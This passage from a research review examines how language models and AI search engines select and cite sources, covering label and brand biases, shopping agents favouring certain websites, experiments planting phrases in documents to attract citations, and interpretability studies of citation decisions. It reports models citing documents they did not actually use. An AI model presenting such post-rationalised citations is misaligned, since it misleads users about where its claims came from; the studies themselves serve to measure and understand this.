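| GPT-4, MS MARCO | 52.2 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

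The effect of the labels varied by model. Mistral cited the relevant document less often when it was labeled as LLM-written, and gained almost nothing from the "human" label. GPT-4 lost almost nothing from the "LLM" label and gained up to 9 points from the "human" label.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked who won the men's singles title at the 2015 Australian Open. In all three conditions, it cited a document that lacked the answer. It also cited the document with the answer, but only when that document was labeled as human-written.

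GPT-4 cited the relevant document for 52% of the MS MARCO questions even when it was the only one of the ten labelled as machine-written, compared with the 10% expected from a single random citation. The models were also usually more confident when citing relevant documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 gave the cited document's number an average probability of about 98% when the document was relevant and 90–93% when it was irrelevant, regardless of the labels.

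The bias remained, at 1.6 to 13.1 points, when the researchers replaced "human" with random personal names. It also remained when they used other search methods or fewer documents. However, the prompt included a notice, rare on ordinary web pages, that some documents came from humans and others from a language model. This may have suggested to the models that the difference was important.

These results don't necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that models strongly favour passages written by language models. Those passages had no author labels, and a model can respond differently to a label than to the features of machine-written text. In Abolghasemi and colleagues' tests without labels, Llama 3 paraphrased documents without adding information. Recall differed by less than 4 points, in no consistent direction, between paraphrasing the relevant document and paraphrasing the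 others, so machine-written style alone seems to make little difference. Tan and colleagues' generated passages were not paraphrases, so they also differed in content.

### Governments, newspapers and journals

A label naming a publisher can be real evidence. If a public records office and an anonymous social media account give different dates for a bridge's opening, and nothing else favors either date, it is reasonable to believe the records office. Experiments with publishers' names mostly test this kind of tie.

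Schuster and colleagues also compared invented sources without repeating any of their tables. The 13 open models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

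Whether a table had a source sometimes mattered more than what the source was. When one table came from a government agency and the other had no source, the small model Gemma-3-4B shifted towards the agency's answer by about 30 percentage points. When the other table came from a social media user, the shift was only about 3 points.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used the names of real publishers. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different sources, and asked which was better. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

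The preferences also depended on the topic. When the models recommended reading for a seminar, they chose the paper labelled as coming from *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They chose products from the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The source's name seems to be a clue to relevance here, since a medical journal is an unlikely place to find the best paper on computer vision.

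Other preferences were harder to defend. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured sources with fewer, whereas all the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment tended to favour popular sources. The models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the label gave its age in years or its founding date. One model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck, apparently because it didn't connect the two.

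Khan and colleagues conclude that source preferences can outweigh content. Part of their evidence comes from real articles on AllSides, a news site that presents left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage side by side. The models' choices among these articles depended more on the outlet than on the text. But articles that AllSides groups together should all be relevant, so the result doesn't show that models would choose an irrelevant document because it came from a famous source.

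### A preferred website against a better match

The strongest evidence that a result's source can outweigh its relevance comes from tests of AI agents that search the web and select products, hotels or papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests. These included recent models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select several or search again.

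To find out which sources each model favoured when the items were equally good, the researchers first split every request into separate requirements, such as a hotel's location or price. They used a language model to judge which requirements each item met, giving it the item's title and a short extract with website names removed. Its labels agreed with human labels about as well as human labels agreed with each other. The researchers then compared items that met exactly the same requirements, showing each list in every rotation so that every item appeared once in every position.

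These comparisons show how much more often a model selects items from a given website than from an average one. All 12 models preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. The models mostly preferred the same sources and avoided the same ones.

To set source against fit, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements except for one. Suppose a user wants a hotel with a pool, parking and breakfast. One hotel has all three, and another has only the pool and parking. An inversion occurs when the agent selects the second hotel and not the first:

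inversion rate = inversions ÷ comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items

The median inversion rate was 19% when both items came from neutral sources. It rose to 68% when the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided, and fell to 2% when the sources were swapped. Avoided sources seem to affect the choice more than preferred ones. In all three domains, most models made more inversions when the better item came from an avoided source and the worse one from a neutral source than when the better item came from a neutral source and the worse one from a preferred source.

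The 68% does not isolate the effect of a website's name. The researchers classified a source as preferred because models often selected its items, and they counted inversions in the same runs. If Booking.com's results had an advantage not covered by the list of requirements, such as clearer descriptions, it would make the site look preferred and also produce inversions. The rate also excludes comparisons in which the agent selected both items or neither.

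Song and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments on the source names. When they hid the web addresses and site names in the same lists of results, the preferences weakened. When they kept an item's title and content but changed its source, every model in every domain selected the item more often with a source the model preferred than with one it avoided. So the name influences the choice, although the experiment with hidden names suggests that it doesn't account for the whole preference.

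The agents may have used the name to fill gaps in the extracts. A short extract often doesn't mention whether a hotel has parking, and an agent may assume that a familiar site is more likely to offer what the user wants. The preference weakened when the researchers supplied the missing information, which is consistent with this explanation. The two items also differed by only one requirement, so an inversion usually means choosing a slightly worse match and doesn't show that an agent would select the wrong kind of product because it came from Walmart.

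## Does a citation show that the model used the document?

A model can cite a relevant and informative document that supports a statement without having got the statement from that document. Readers tend to assume that a cited document both supports the statement and was the model's source for it.

### Support and influence

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced it. The table applies this distinction to four ways a model could answer "Berlin" to their question about the capital of Germany.

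| How the model arrives at its answer and citation | Correct? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" in a document, answers from it and cites it | Yes | Yes |
| It answers from its training, then cites the same document because it agrees | Yes | No |
| It answers from its training, then cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin" | No | No |
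| It works out the answer from a page saying that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites that page | No | No |

The Bonn page fails because it doesn't state the answer, even though the model used the page. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for answering from training and then looking for a document to cite. If the model finds a document that agrees, the answer and link are the same as with a faithful citation, so the user can't tell the difference by opening the link.

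Researchers can test whether a cited document influenced the answer by changing the input. If they alter the fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. If they add an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues ran the second test.

### Planting a phrase in another document

They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. With its standard prompt, the model judges which documents are relevant, lists the ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes the answer again with citations. Because the model writes the answer before adding citations, this process makes post-rationalisation easier.

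The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from Natural Questions using five documents. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it wrote "Carl Weathers" and cited two of them.
2. The researchers copied the cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether it repeated the phrase and now cited the doctored document for it.

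In the *Rocky* example, the researchers added Carl Weathers's name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, so the passage ended mid-sentence with "that Carl Weathers". The model cited this passage alongside the two original documents.

The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% (273 of 476) when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% (290 of 525) when the model had cited it for something else.

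Wallat and colleagues' experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, so it doesn't support their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the name from the two original documents and cited both faithfully, then added a third citation that was wrong. The percentages also leave out the 30–37% of trials in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Counting those as trials in which the phrase attracted no citation lowers the highest figure from 57% to 39%.

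### Topic and words together

When the researchers planted the phrase in a relevant document, the model cited that document 57% of the time, compared with only 12% for a random document. Relevance alone had not been enough to attract a citation, because the researchers chose relevant documents that the model had left uncited. This suggests that the model tends to cite documents that are on topic and also contain the words of its answer. If so, adding "4 March 1890" to the description of the Forth Bridge should attract a citation far more often than adding it to the card-game page.

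Two details of the setup may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers added each random document to the end of the list but left the relevant ones in their original places, and Command R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth. The first was also the top search result, so the model probably cited it more partly because it was more relevant. The prompt also lets the model dismiss a random document, such as a speech by Nixon, as irrelevant before it starts to write.

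Citing a doctored document isn't always a clear error. The card-game page with a date at the end doesn't mention a railway bridge, so citing it for the opening date is a mistake. But a person who read the description of the bridge followed by "4 March 1890" might reasonably guess that the bridge opened on that date. The doctored description would be weak evidence for the date, and the date page would still be the better source.

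*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 preprint, reports the same 12%, 57% and 55% but adds a check on this problem. When the researchers gave the model only the doctored document it had cited, it produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases. It did so in about 30–40% when given the documents it had originally cited.

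Most doctored documents therefore don't seem to contain enough for the model to reach the answer. But the model usually failed with the original documents as well, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers suggest that the model's wording is unstable and that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful. When the model did produce the phrase from a doctored document, it may have been recalling the answer or treating the stray words as a hint.

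### A repeat with the missing control

Some of these citations might have appeared without the planted phrase, just because the researchers changed the context. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and subtracted this background rate:

effect of the phrase = P(cites the document | phrase planted) − P(cites the document | no phrase)

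The background rate is how often a model cites a document without the planted phrase. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, this rate is zero by design, because removing the phrase restores the original input and this model always gives the same output for the same input. For random documents, the measured rate was only 17 in 7,625 cases across four models and four sets of questions.

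The control matters most for documents already cited for something else. Counting any citation of the doctored document gives a rate of 79–90%, but the rate is 100% without the planted phrase, because the researchers selected these documents for being cited. The 79–90% rate therefore doesn't show that the phrase caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only citations for the planted phrase.

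The table compares the two studies on Natural Questions. The Qwen column shows the effect of the phrase, counting only citations for the planted statement.

| Where the phrase went | Command R+, phrase repeated (%) | Command R+, all trials (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random document | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Relevant but uncited document | 57 | 39 | 14 |
| Document cited for something else | 55 | 35 | 13 |

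The models reacted similarly to random documents, but Command R+ followed the phrase far more often when documents were already on topic. One likely reason is that Command R+ often cites several documents for a statement and can simply add another. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage could be cited only in place of the original. They also replaced existing passages with random ones instead of adding the random ones to the end of the list.

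Topic still had some effect on Qwen. On all four question sets, the phrase attracted more citations in relevant passages than in random ones, though the gap was small on two of them. The rate for relevant passages varied by question set, from 2.9% on one based on web pages to 14.8% on one based on Wikipedia.

Adding a few words to a document can be enough to make a model cite it. In one example, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned the Joker. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

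Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model might cite such a passage because it was told to answer from the passages and this one now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation. The explanation seems especially plausible for Natural Questions, where all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions. If the phrase was added to another part of the article about the right person or film, that passage is a fairly reasonable source to cite.

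### Changing the fact in the documents

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had a model answer a question from five passages. They found a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They discarded the 19–24% of cases that fitted neither description.

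When researchers changed the date of the first iPhone in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. The date is wrong, but the citation is faithful because the model took the date from the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model wrote the correct date, 1037, and still cited two of the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation (%) | Passage-based claims with a citation (%) |
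| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The models followed the altered passages in at least 84% of the cases that counted, which is much more reassuring than the figure of 57%. But when a model answered from memory, it was about as likely to add a citation as when it used a passage, so readers can infer almost nothing from a citation about where a claim came from.

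Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, perhaps because they have memorized more. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have run this test on the flagship models of 2026. Extrapolating to them would be risky, partly because larger models may react to the test itself. Qwen2.5-14B flagged the altered value in about a quarter of all cases. When a passage dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, for example, the model repeated the date but noted that the source might be wrong. The researchers counted such answers as based on the passages. Excluding them would put the model's rate of memory claims at 20.0%.

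The rates also depend on how plausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years from the truth, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. Answering from memory is reasonable when a passage gives an absurd date, and a model that does so may still have based its original answer on the unaltered passage. The rates for small changes are therefore probably the better guide to how often a model ignores its sources.

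In an early version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered passages even when it knew the original value. It could produce this value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. It answered from memory in 13.2% of cases when it could produce the value by itself, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't.

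### Checking citations from outside

Developers often check citations with a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such programs could identify claims that a model made from memory rather than from the passages. They scored each program by the probability that it would rate a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The support checker averaged 0.51.

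The paper attributes this result to models answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees with the answer, which passes the check. That would be true of ordinary post-rationalised citations, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. The checkers must have overlooked the changed numbers, which is a more ordinary weakness and perhaps fixable.

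Comparing the model's prediction of the number with and without the passages worked better, with an average score of 0.79, but it was still too unreliable to use. At best, 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory, so most of its warnings would have been false alarms. The method also has to be given the number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

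### Tracing the decision to cite

Tests that compare a model's inputs and outputs can show that a citation responds to a change, but not how. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to look inside Llama-3.1-8B. This model processes text in 32 layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and others called MLPs transform the information at each token separately. Activation patching copies some activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

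The model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", and once with a distractor. The model was instructed to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer, the model had to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence.

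The researchers measured the difference D between the model's scores for the bracket and the full stop, and calculated how much of the effect of the document a patch reproduced:

patching score = (D after patching − D with distractor) ÷ (D with relevant document − D with distractor)

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If copying one component's activations from the relevant run raises D from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, or 0.25, which means that component can restore a quarter of the preference for citing.

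The results suggest three stages:

- **Early matching:** An MLP in the first layer adds information to the name "Uganda" in the document, and later components pass it to the same name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but replacing the activations at this one word could restore or remove the tendency to cite.
- **Checks in the middle layers:** Many components in layers 10 to 20 contribute. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any single head usually brought back only 10–30%. This is what one would expect if several conditions must all hold before the model cites.
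- **A late decision:** At the last token of the answer, components including an attention head in layer 24 raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow rules, especially matching names, and that it may run in parallel with answering. They had expected that if the citation depended on using the document, the activations at the answer would be among the most important, but those activations were not. However, they did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't say how much citing and answering overlap.

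### The missing condition

The design of the distractors also weakens the evidence for name matching. The distractors are sentences of the same form about other things, such as "Tirana is the capital of Albania". The relevant document therefore differs from them both in naming Uganda and in containing the answer, Kampala. A model that matches names would cite the relevant document, but so would a model that recognises the answer.

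The patching result at the word "Uganda" doesn't settle this, because the activations there could show that the name matched, that the document gives the capital, or both. The question comes after the document, so the model has already read "Kampala" when it reaches that word.

The missing condition is a document that names Uganda without giving its capital, such as "The shilling is the currency of Uganda". If the model answered "Kampala" and cited this document, a matching name would be enough to produce a citation. If it answered without citing the document, the citation must depend on more than the name. A document with the answer but not the name, such as "Kampala is the capital of the country", would complete the test. Patching between documents that differ only in the name or only in the answer could then show which components respond to each.

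This is the same contrast as the one between the date page and the description of the Forth Bridge. Models that grade relevance can sometimes tell an answer from a list of matching words, so models may also be able to do this when they cite.

### Strengthening and weakening the components

Van Dort and Heuss then scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Raising the outputs of one set by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Lowering the outputs of another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, though with so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 87%.

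These repairs confirm that the components influence whether the model cites, but not that they distinguish good documents from bad ones. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to every question, raising the components' outputs increased both correct and spurious citations, and lowering the outputs reduced both, so the adjustment seems mostly to change how much the model cites.

They also tried it on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. Success meant citing all the necessary documents and no others. Raising the outputs by 20% increased the success rate from 0.001 to 0.024, a large relative gain, but the model still failed on nearly 98% of the questions. Some failures were only a matter of format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets. The original experiments used a single document, so they concern whether to cite at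 all, and choosing among several documents may involve other components.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied citations in longer reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. Another language model judged whether each cited document supported the statement that cited it. The MLPs, which researchers associate with knowledge stored during training, changed the activations more when the model wrote a correct citation than when it wrote a wrong one. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was using its own knowledge to confirm what the document said.

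That would be a good use of memory, but post-rationalisation could produce the same pattern. A model that has already memorised a fact should be able to pick a document that agrees with it more easily, and the citation would then be correct even if the document had no influence on the answer. The study measured only whether citations were correct, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

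### When the model settles on a document

Ki and colleagues, who found that models cite a document less accurately after it has been translated from English, also examined at which layer the choice of document emerges. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. For each statement, they recorded whether this token was the number of the right document, the number of a wrong one, or something else.

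In Llama-3.1 8B, no document numbers appeared in the first 17 layers. Right and wrong numbers first appeared around layers 18 to 20, and both peaked sharply at layer 22. After that, the count of wrong numbers stayed steady, while right numbers gradually replaced invalid output. The model did not start with an English document and then switch to the right one.

Ki and colleagues infer that the model's choice forms at around layer 22 and rarely changes afterwards. The counts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the total could stay steady while some statements switch from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The choice might also exist earlier in a form that the logit lens can't detect. Dassen and colleagues avoided the logit lens because they consider it an unreliable way to measure a model's internal state.

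In Llama-3.3 70B, document numbers were most common at layers 52 to 57 of 80, while in Qwen-3 14B they became common only in the last three of its 40 layers. In Qwen-3 8B, correct numbers appeared, were replaced by invalid output, and returned at the end. So at most the Llama models have a fixed decision point about two-thirds of the way through their layers.

### Do English documents also influence the output more?

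A model could cite English documents more often without relying on them more. To test this, Ki and colleagues used ContextCite, a method that estimates the influence of each sentence in the context. It removes different combinations of sentences, records how the probability of a statement changes, and fits the formula

f(m) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + b

Here mᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and f(m) is the predicted probability of the statement on a logarithmic scale. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i raises that probability, and b is a constant.

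The researchers checked how often the most influential sentence came from the cited document, and how large its weight was. For all six models, both measures were highest when the cited document was in English. They conclude that the preference for English affects what the models rely on as well as what they cite.

This is useful evidence, but it has the same weakness as the citation results, because the statements share words with the English documents. Removing an English sentence would make those exact words less likely, even if the model understood the translation equally well.

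An influential document also isn't necessarily where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could tell which of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory and which were based on the passages. It scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Ki and colleagues compared documents with one another instead, but the explanation Abbas and colleagues gave applies to both tests. If the context contains both the date page and the French page about the Forth Bridge, removing either one leaves the date in the other. The probability of "1890" may then barely change, even if the model got the date from the removed page.

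## Do commercial AI search engines choose sources the same way?

Commercial AI search engines also tend to cite pages that match the question, but much of the choice happens during the search, before the model reads any pages. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model a fixed set of documents. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity write their own search queries and fetch their own pages, so a good page can go uncited because the search never found it.

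Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing or changing web pages so that AI search engines cite them more. Consultants often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, or structured data, which is code that describes a page's contents to machines. Much of the research on how these engines choose sources comes from people who run citation-tracking services, so it matters who did each study.

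### Comparing pages on the same website

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days, from June to September 2026, and analysed 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. The questions included 651 about home internet in the US, a market with a few large brands, and 55 about software for writing business proposals, a market with many small vendors. The figures below are for home internet unless stated otherwise.

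The engines differed a lot in how much they cited. ChatGPT linked to an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini to 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Internet providers' own websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's.

A page on a popular website may get more citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the page. The researchers therefore compared each page only with others on the same website, using the model

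log₂(1 + c) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Here c is the number of citations a page received over the 90 days, α is a baseline for its website, and each x is a feature of the page. Each β estimates how citations vary with that feature among pages on the same website. For example, a β of 0.208 means about 15.5% more citations, because 2^0.208 is 1.155.

The researchers used embedding similarity to find the paragraph on each page that best matched any of the questions. Pages where that paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations, and pages with a title one standard deviation closer had 14.1% more. Of the 14 features, only these two passed all five statistical tests, and both passed again in the software market.

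Embedding similarity is closer to topical relevance than to informativeness, so the description of the Forth Bridge might score nearly as well as the page with the opening date. As in ConflictingQA, pages that closely match the query probably also tend to answer it clearly, so the result can't show whether the engines favour the close match or the clear answer.

The modest effect also understates how much relevance matters, because the comparison included only pages with at least two citations, which excludes most irrelevant pages. When the researchers compared 4,513 cited pages on the providers' websites with 5,262 pages there that no engine had cited, a match one standard deviation better multiplied the odds of being cited at all by 11.9. Relevance seems to have a large effect on whether an engine cites a page and for which questions, but a much smaller effect on how often.

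### Why FAQ blocks seem to work

Across websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations. Within websites they had 3.4% fewer, which is not significantly different from zero. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Website | Pages with an FAQ | Pages without an FAQ | Citations per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large provider | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Small provider | 2 | 8 | 5 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ average as many citations as pages without one. But across both websites, the ten pages with an FAQ average 17 citations, (8 × 20 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10, and the ten without one average 8. Comparing all the pages at once therefore makes the effect of the large provider's popularity look like an effect of the FAQ.

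The same pattern was weaker in the real data. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. Summary boxes, author names, structured data and faster loading also seemed to help when comparing different websites, but had no significant effect when comparing pages from the same website.

An FAQ can still help if it answers a question the page did not cover before, because the page's best paragraph will then match that question better. This benefit is part of the model's estimate for matching, so the FAQ estimate covers only an FAQ's other effects.

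### Finding a page and choosing it

For ChatGPT, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website. Day-to-day chance can't explain most of the rest. Across all three engines, a page's citations on odd days correlated at 0.82 with its citations on even days, and the researchers attribute only about 10% of the variation to chance.

Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions to the model behind ChatGPT 13 more times through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which returns the model's search queries and a ranked list of the pages they found. On average, the search found 26 pages and the model cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20.

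How often a page appeared in these lists and how often it reached the top five explained 32% of the within-website variation in ChatGPT's citations (95% confidence interval 24–42%). In the software market, they explained 30%, compared with 10% for page features, but with only 629 pages the difference was not statistically significant.

Relevance may still matter despite these percentages. The model cited only pages that its search had returned, so being returned is naturally a good predictor of citation. The search also selects pages partly by their content. Its ranking correlated more with closeness in meaning to the search queries (0.20) than with shared words (0.08), but both correlations are weak and leave most of the ranking unexplained.

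The page features may also have measured relevance to the wrong text. Chen and Koudas compared pages with the users' questions, but ChatGPT searches with its own queries, which a page may not match even if it matches the question. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question. They kept 43% of the question's words, and 28% of them added a brand that the user had not mentioned. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages.

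The model's training affects these queries. With search turned off, the researchers asked the model which brands it would recommend for each question. Brands it had named appeared in its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for brands it had not named. Of the pages that ChatGPT found, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

The API may not behave like the ChatGPT that most people use. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, including its search queries and the pages it found. They asked two versions, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, 80 questions, 20 times each. The consumer product rewrote questions too, and in the runs where its queries were visible, it never searched for a user's exact words.

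However, rank mattered less there. ChatGPT still cited 24% of the pages beyond position 15 with GPT-5.3 and 19% with GPT-5.5. These rates are higher than Chen and Koudas's 3.5% partly because Jiang and colleagues also counted supporting pages attached to a cited page, even if users could not see them separately. The consumer product also cited more pages per answer. Still, the steep drop in the API results is probably a poor estimate of what happens on the website. Searches through Google and OpenAI's API together found only 28% and 26% of the pages that the two consumer versions cited.

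Jiang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT tended to cite pages with longer extracts in the search results. About 17% of cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of uncited ones. A longer extract is more likely to contain a complete answer, and Tan and colleagues found that models favour complete passages. But length is a crude measure of information, and long and short extracts may come from different kinds of website.

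### Source order and brand names

A page ranked first is usually also the first one the model reads, so ordinary search results can't separate the effects of rank and position. Chen and Koudas separated them by giving the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotating the order so that every source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57–59% of answers in every position, unlike the open models that cited documents in the middle less accurately.

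Position therefore explains some of why ChatGPT cites top-ranked pages more often, but probably not most of it. In the test, a source was 1.4 times as likely to be cited when it came first as when it came last, whereas ChatGPT was about 12 times as likely to cite a page ranked first in its search results as one ranked 11 to 20. The effect of position could be larger with 26 sources than with eight. Search ranking still predicted citations when the order was random, so highly ranked pages seem to have other qualities that make the model more likely to cite them.

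Another test measured how brand names affect rankings. The researchers wrote similar-length descriptions of five products, added an excerpt about each from another website, and asked the models to rank the top three. They showed or hid the names while keeping the facts the same. For ChatGPT's model, showing brand names changed how often products reached the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did, and for Gemini's, 3.3 times as much. Showing publishers' names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times.

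Some of the changes were large. With its name visible, the internet provider Spectrum reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often, while Google Fiber reached it 12 points more often. The names may carry real information, since a cable company is a doubtful recommendation for someone who wants fibre. But the effect remained when ChatGPT was told that the names were random and carried no information. The same description then reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, compared with 60% expected by chance.

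These were product rankings, so they don't show that a brand name attracts citations, though other results suggest that it might. Among pages at the same rank in the API searches, those on websites the model already recommended without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. Memory also affected the answers directly. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand, so the recommendation may not have come from the search.

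Chen and Koudas tested only two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and larger ones may choose differently. All the questions were commercial, and the researchers wrote them for organisations that use their own monitoring platform. They could analyse only 63% of the cited home-internet pages. Except in the controlled tests, the results are associations, and pages on the same website can differ in ways they didn't measure.

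In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) tested a wider range of models without the search step. For each of 229 questions, they gave up to ten models the same five sources and measured how much of each answer drew on each source, based on the sentences that cited it. They then scored how well different methods predicted the ranking of the sources, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

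| Prediction based on | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Position in the prompt | 0.13 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 0.13 |
| Rerankers trained to judge relevance | 0.34–0.45 |
| Best models asked how much an answer would rely on each source | 0.58 |
| The other models' citations | 0.70 |

The models largely agreed on which sources to use, and neither position nor shared words explains much of that agreement. Relevance explains more, but the rerankers' scores are still well below the level of agreement between the models. The models may also have responded to how much each source contributed to the answer, which the experiment did not measure separately. Bajemon and Rochet work for TW3 Partners, which has its own tool for predicting citations, but they have released their data and code.

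### A larger study by a company in the business

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) draws on about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks how often AI engines cite its clients. Its analysts wrote the questions for 19 business-software companies. Moore and Dunne examined about 10,000 of the cited pages, and their main analysis covers the 4,015 that belonged to clients or their competitors.

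The best predictor of citations was the overlap between the words on a page and the words in all the questions written for a client:

overlap = distinct words in both ÷ distinct words in either

Among pages on the same website, those with one standard deviation more word overlap had about 29% more citations. Pages whose title or best paragraph was a closer match had only 8–9% more. Chen and Koudas found the opposite order, with 9.1% for word overlap and 15.5% for the best paragraph.

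This disagreement makes it hard to say whether commercial engines respond more to shared words or to shared meaning. Both studies computed overlap against the whole set of questions, so a page that shares a few words with many questions can score highly, and it also has more chances to be cited. The overlap score therefore partly measures how many questions a page covers. A strong link between overlap and citation doesn't mean that engines match words when they choose a source for a single question.

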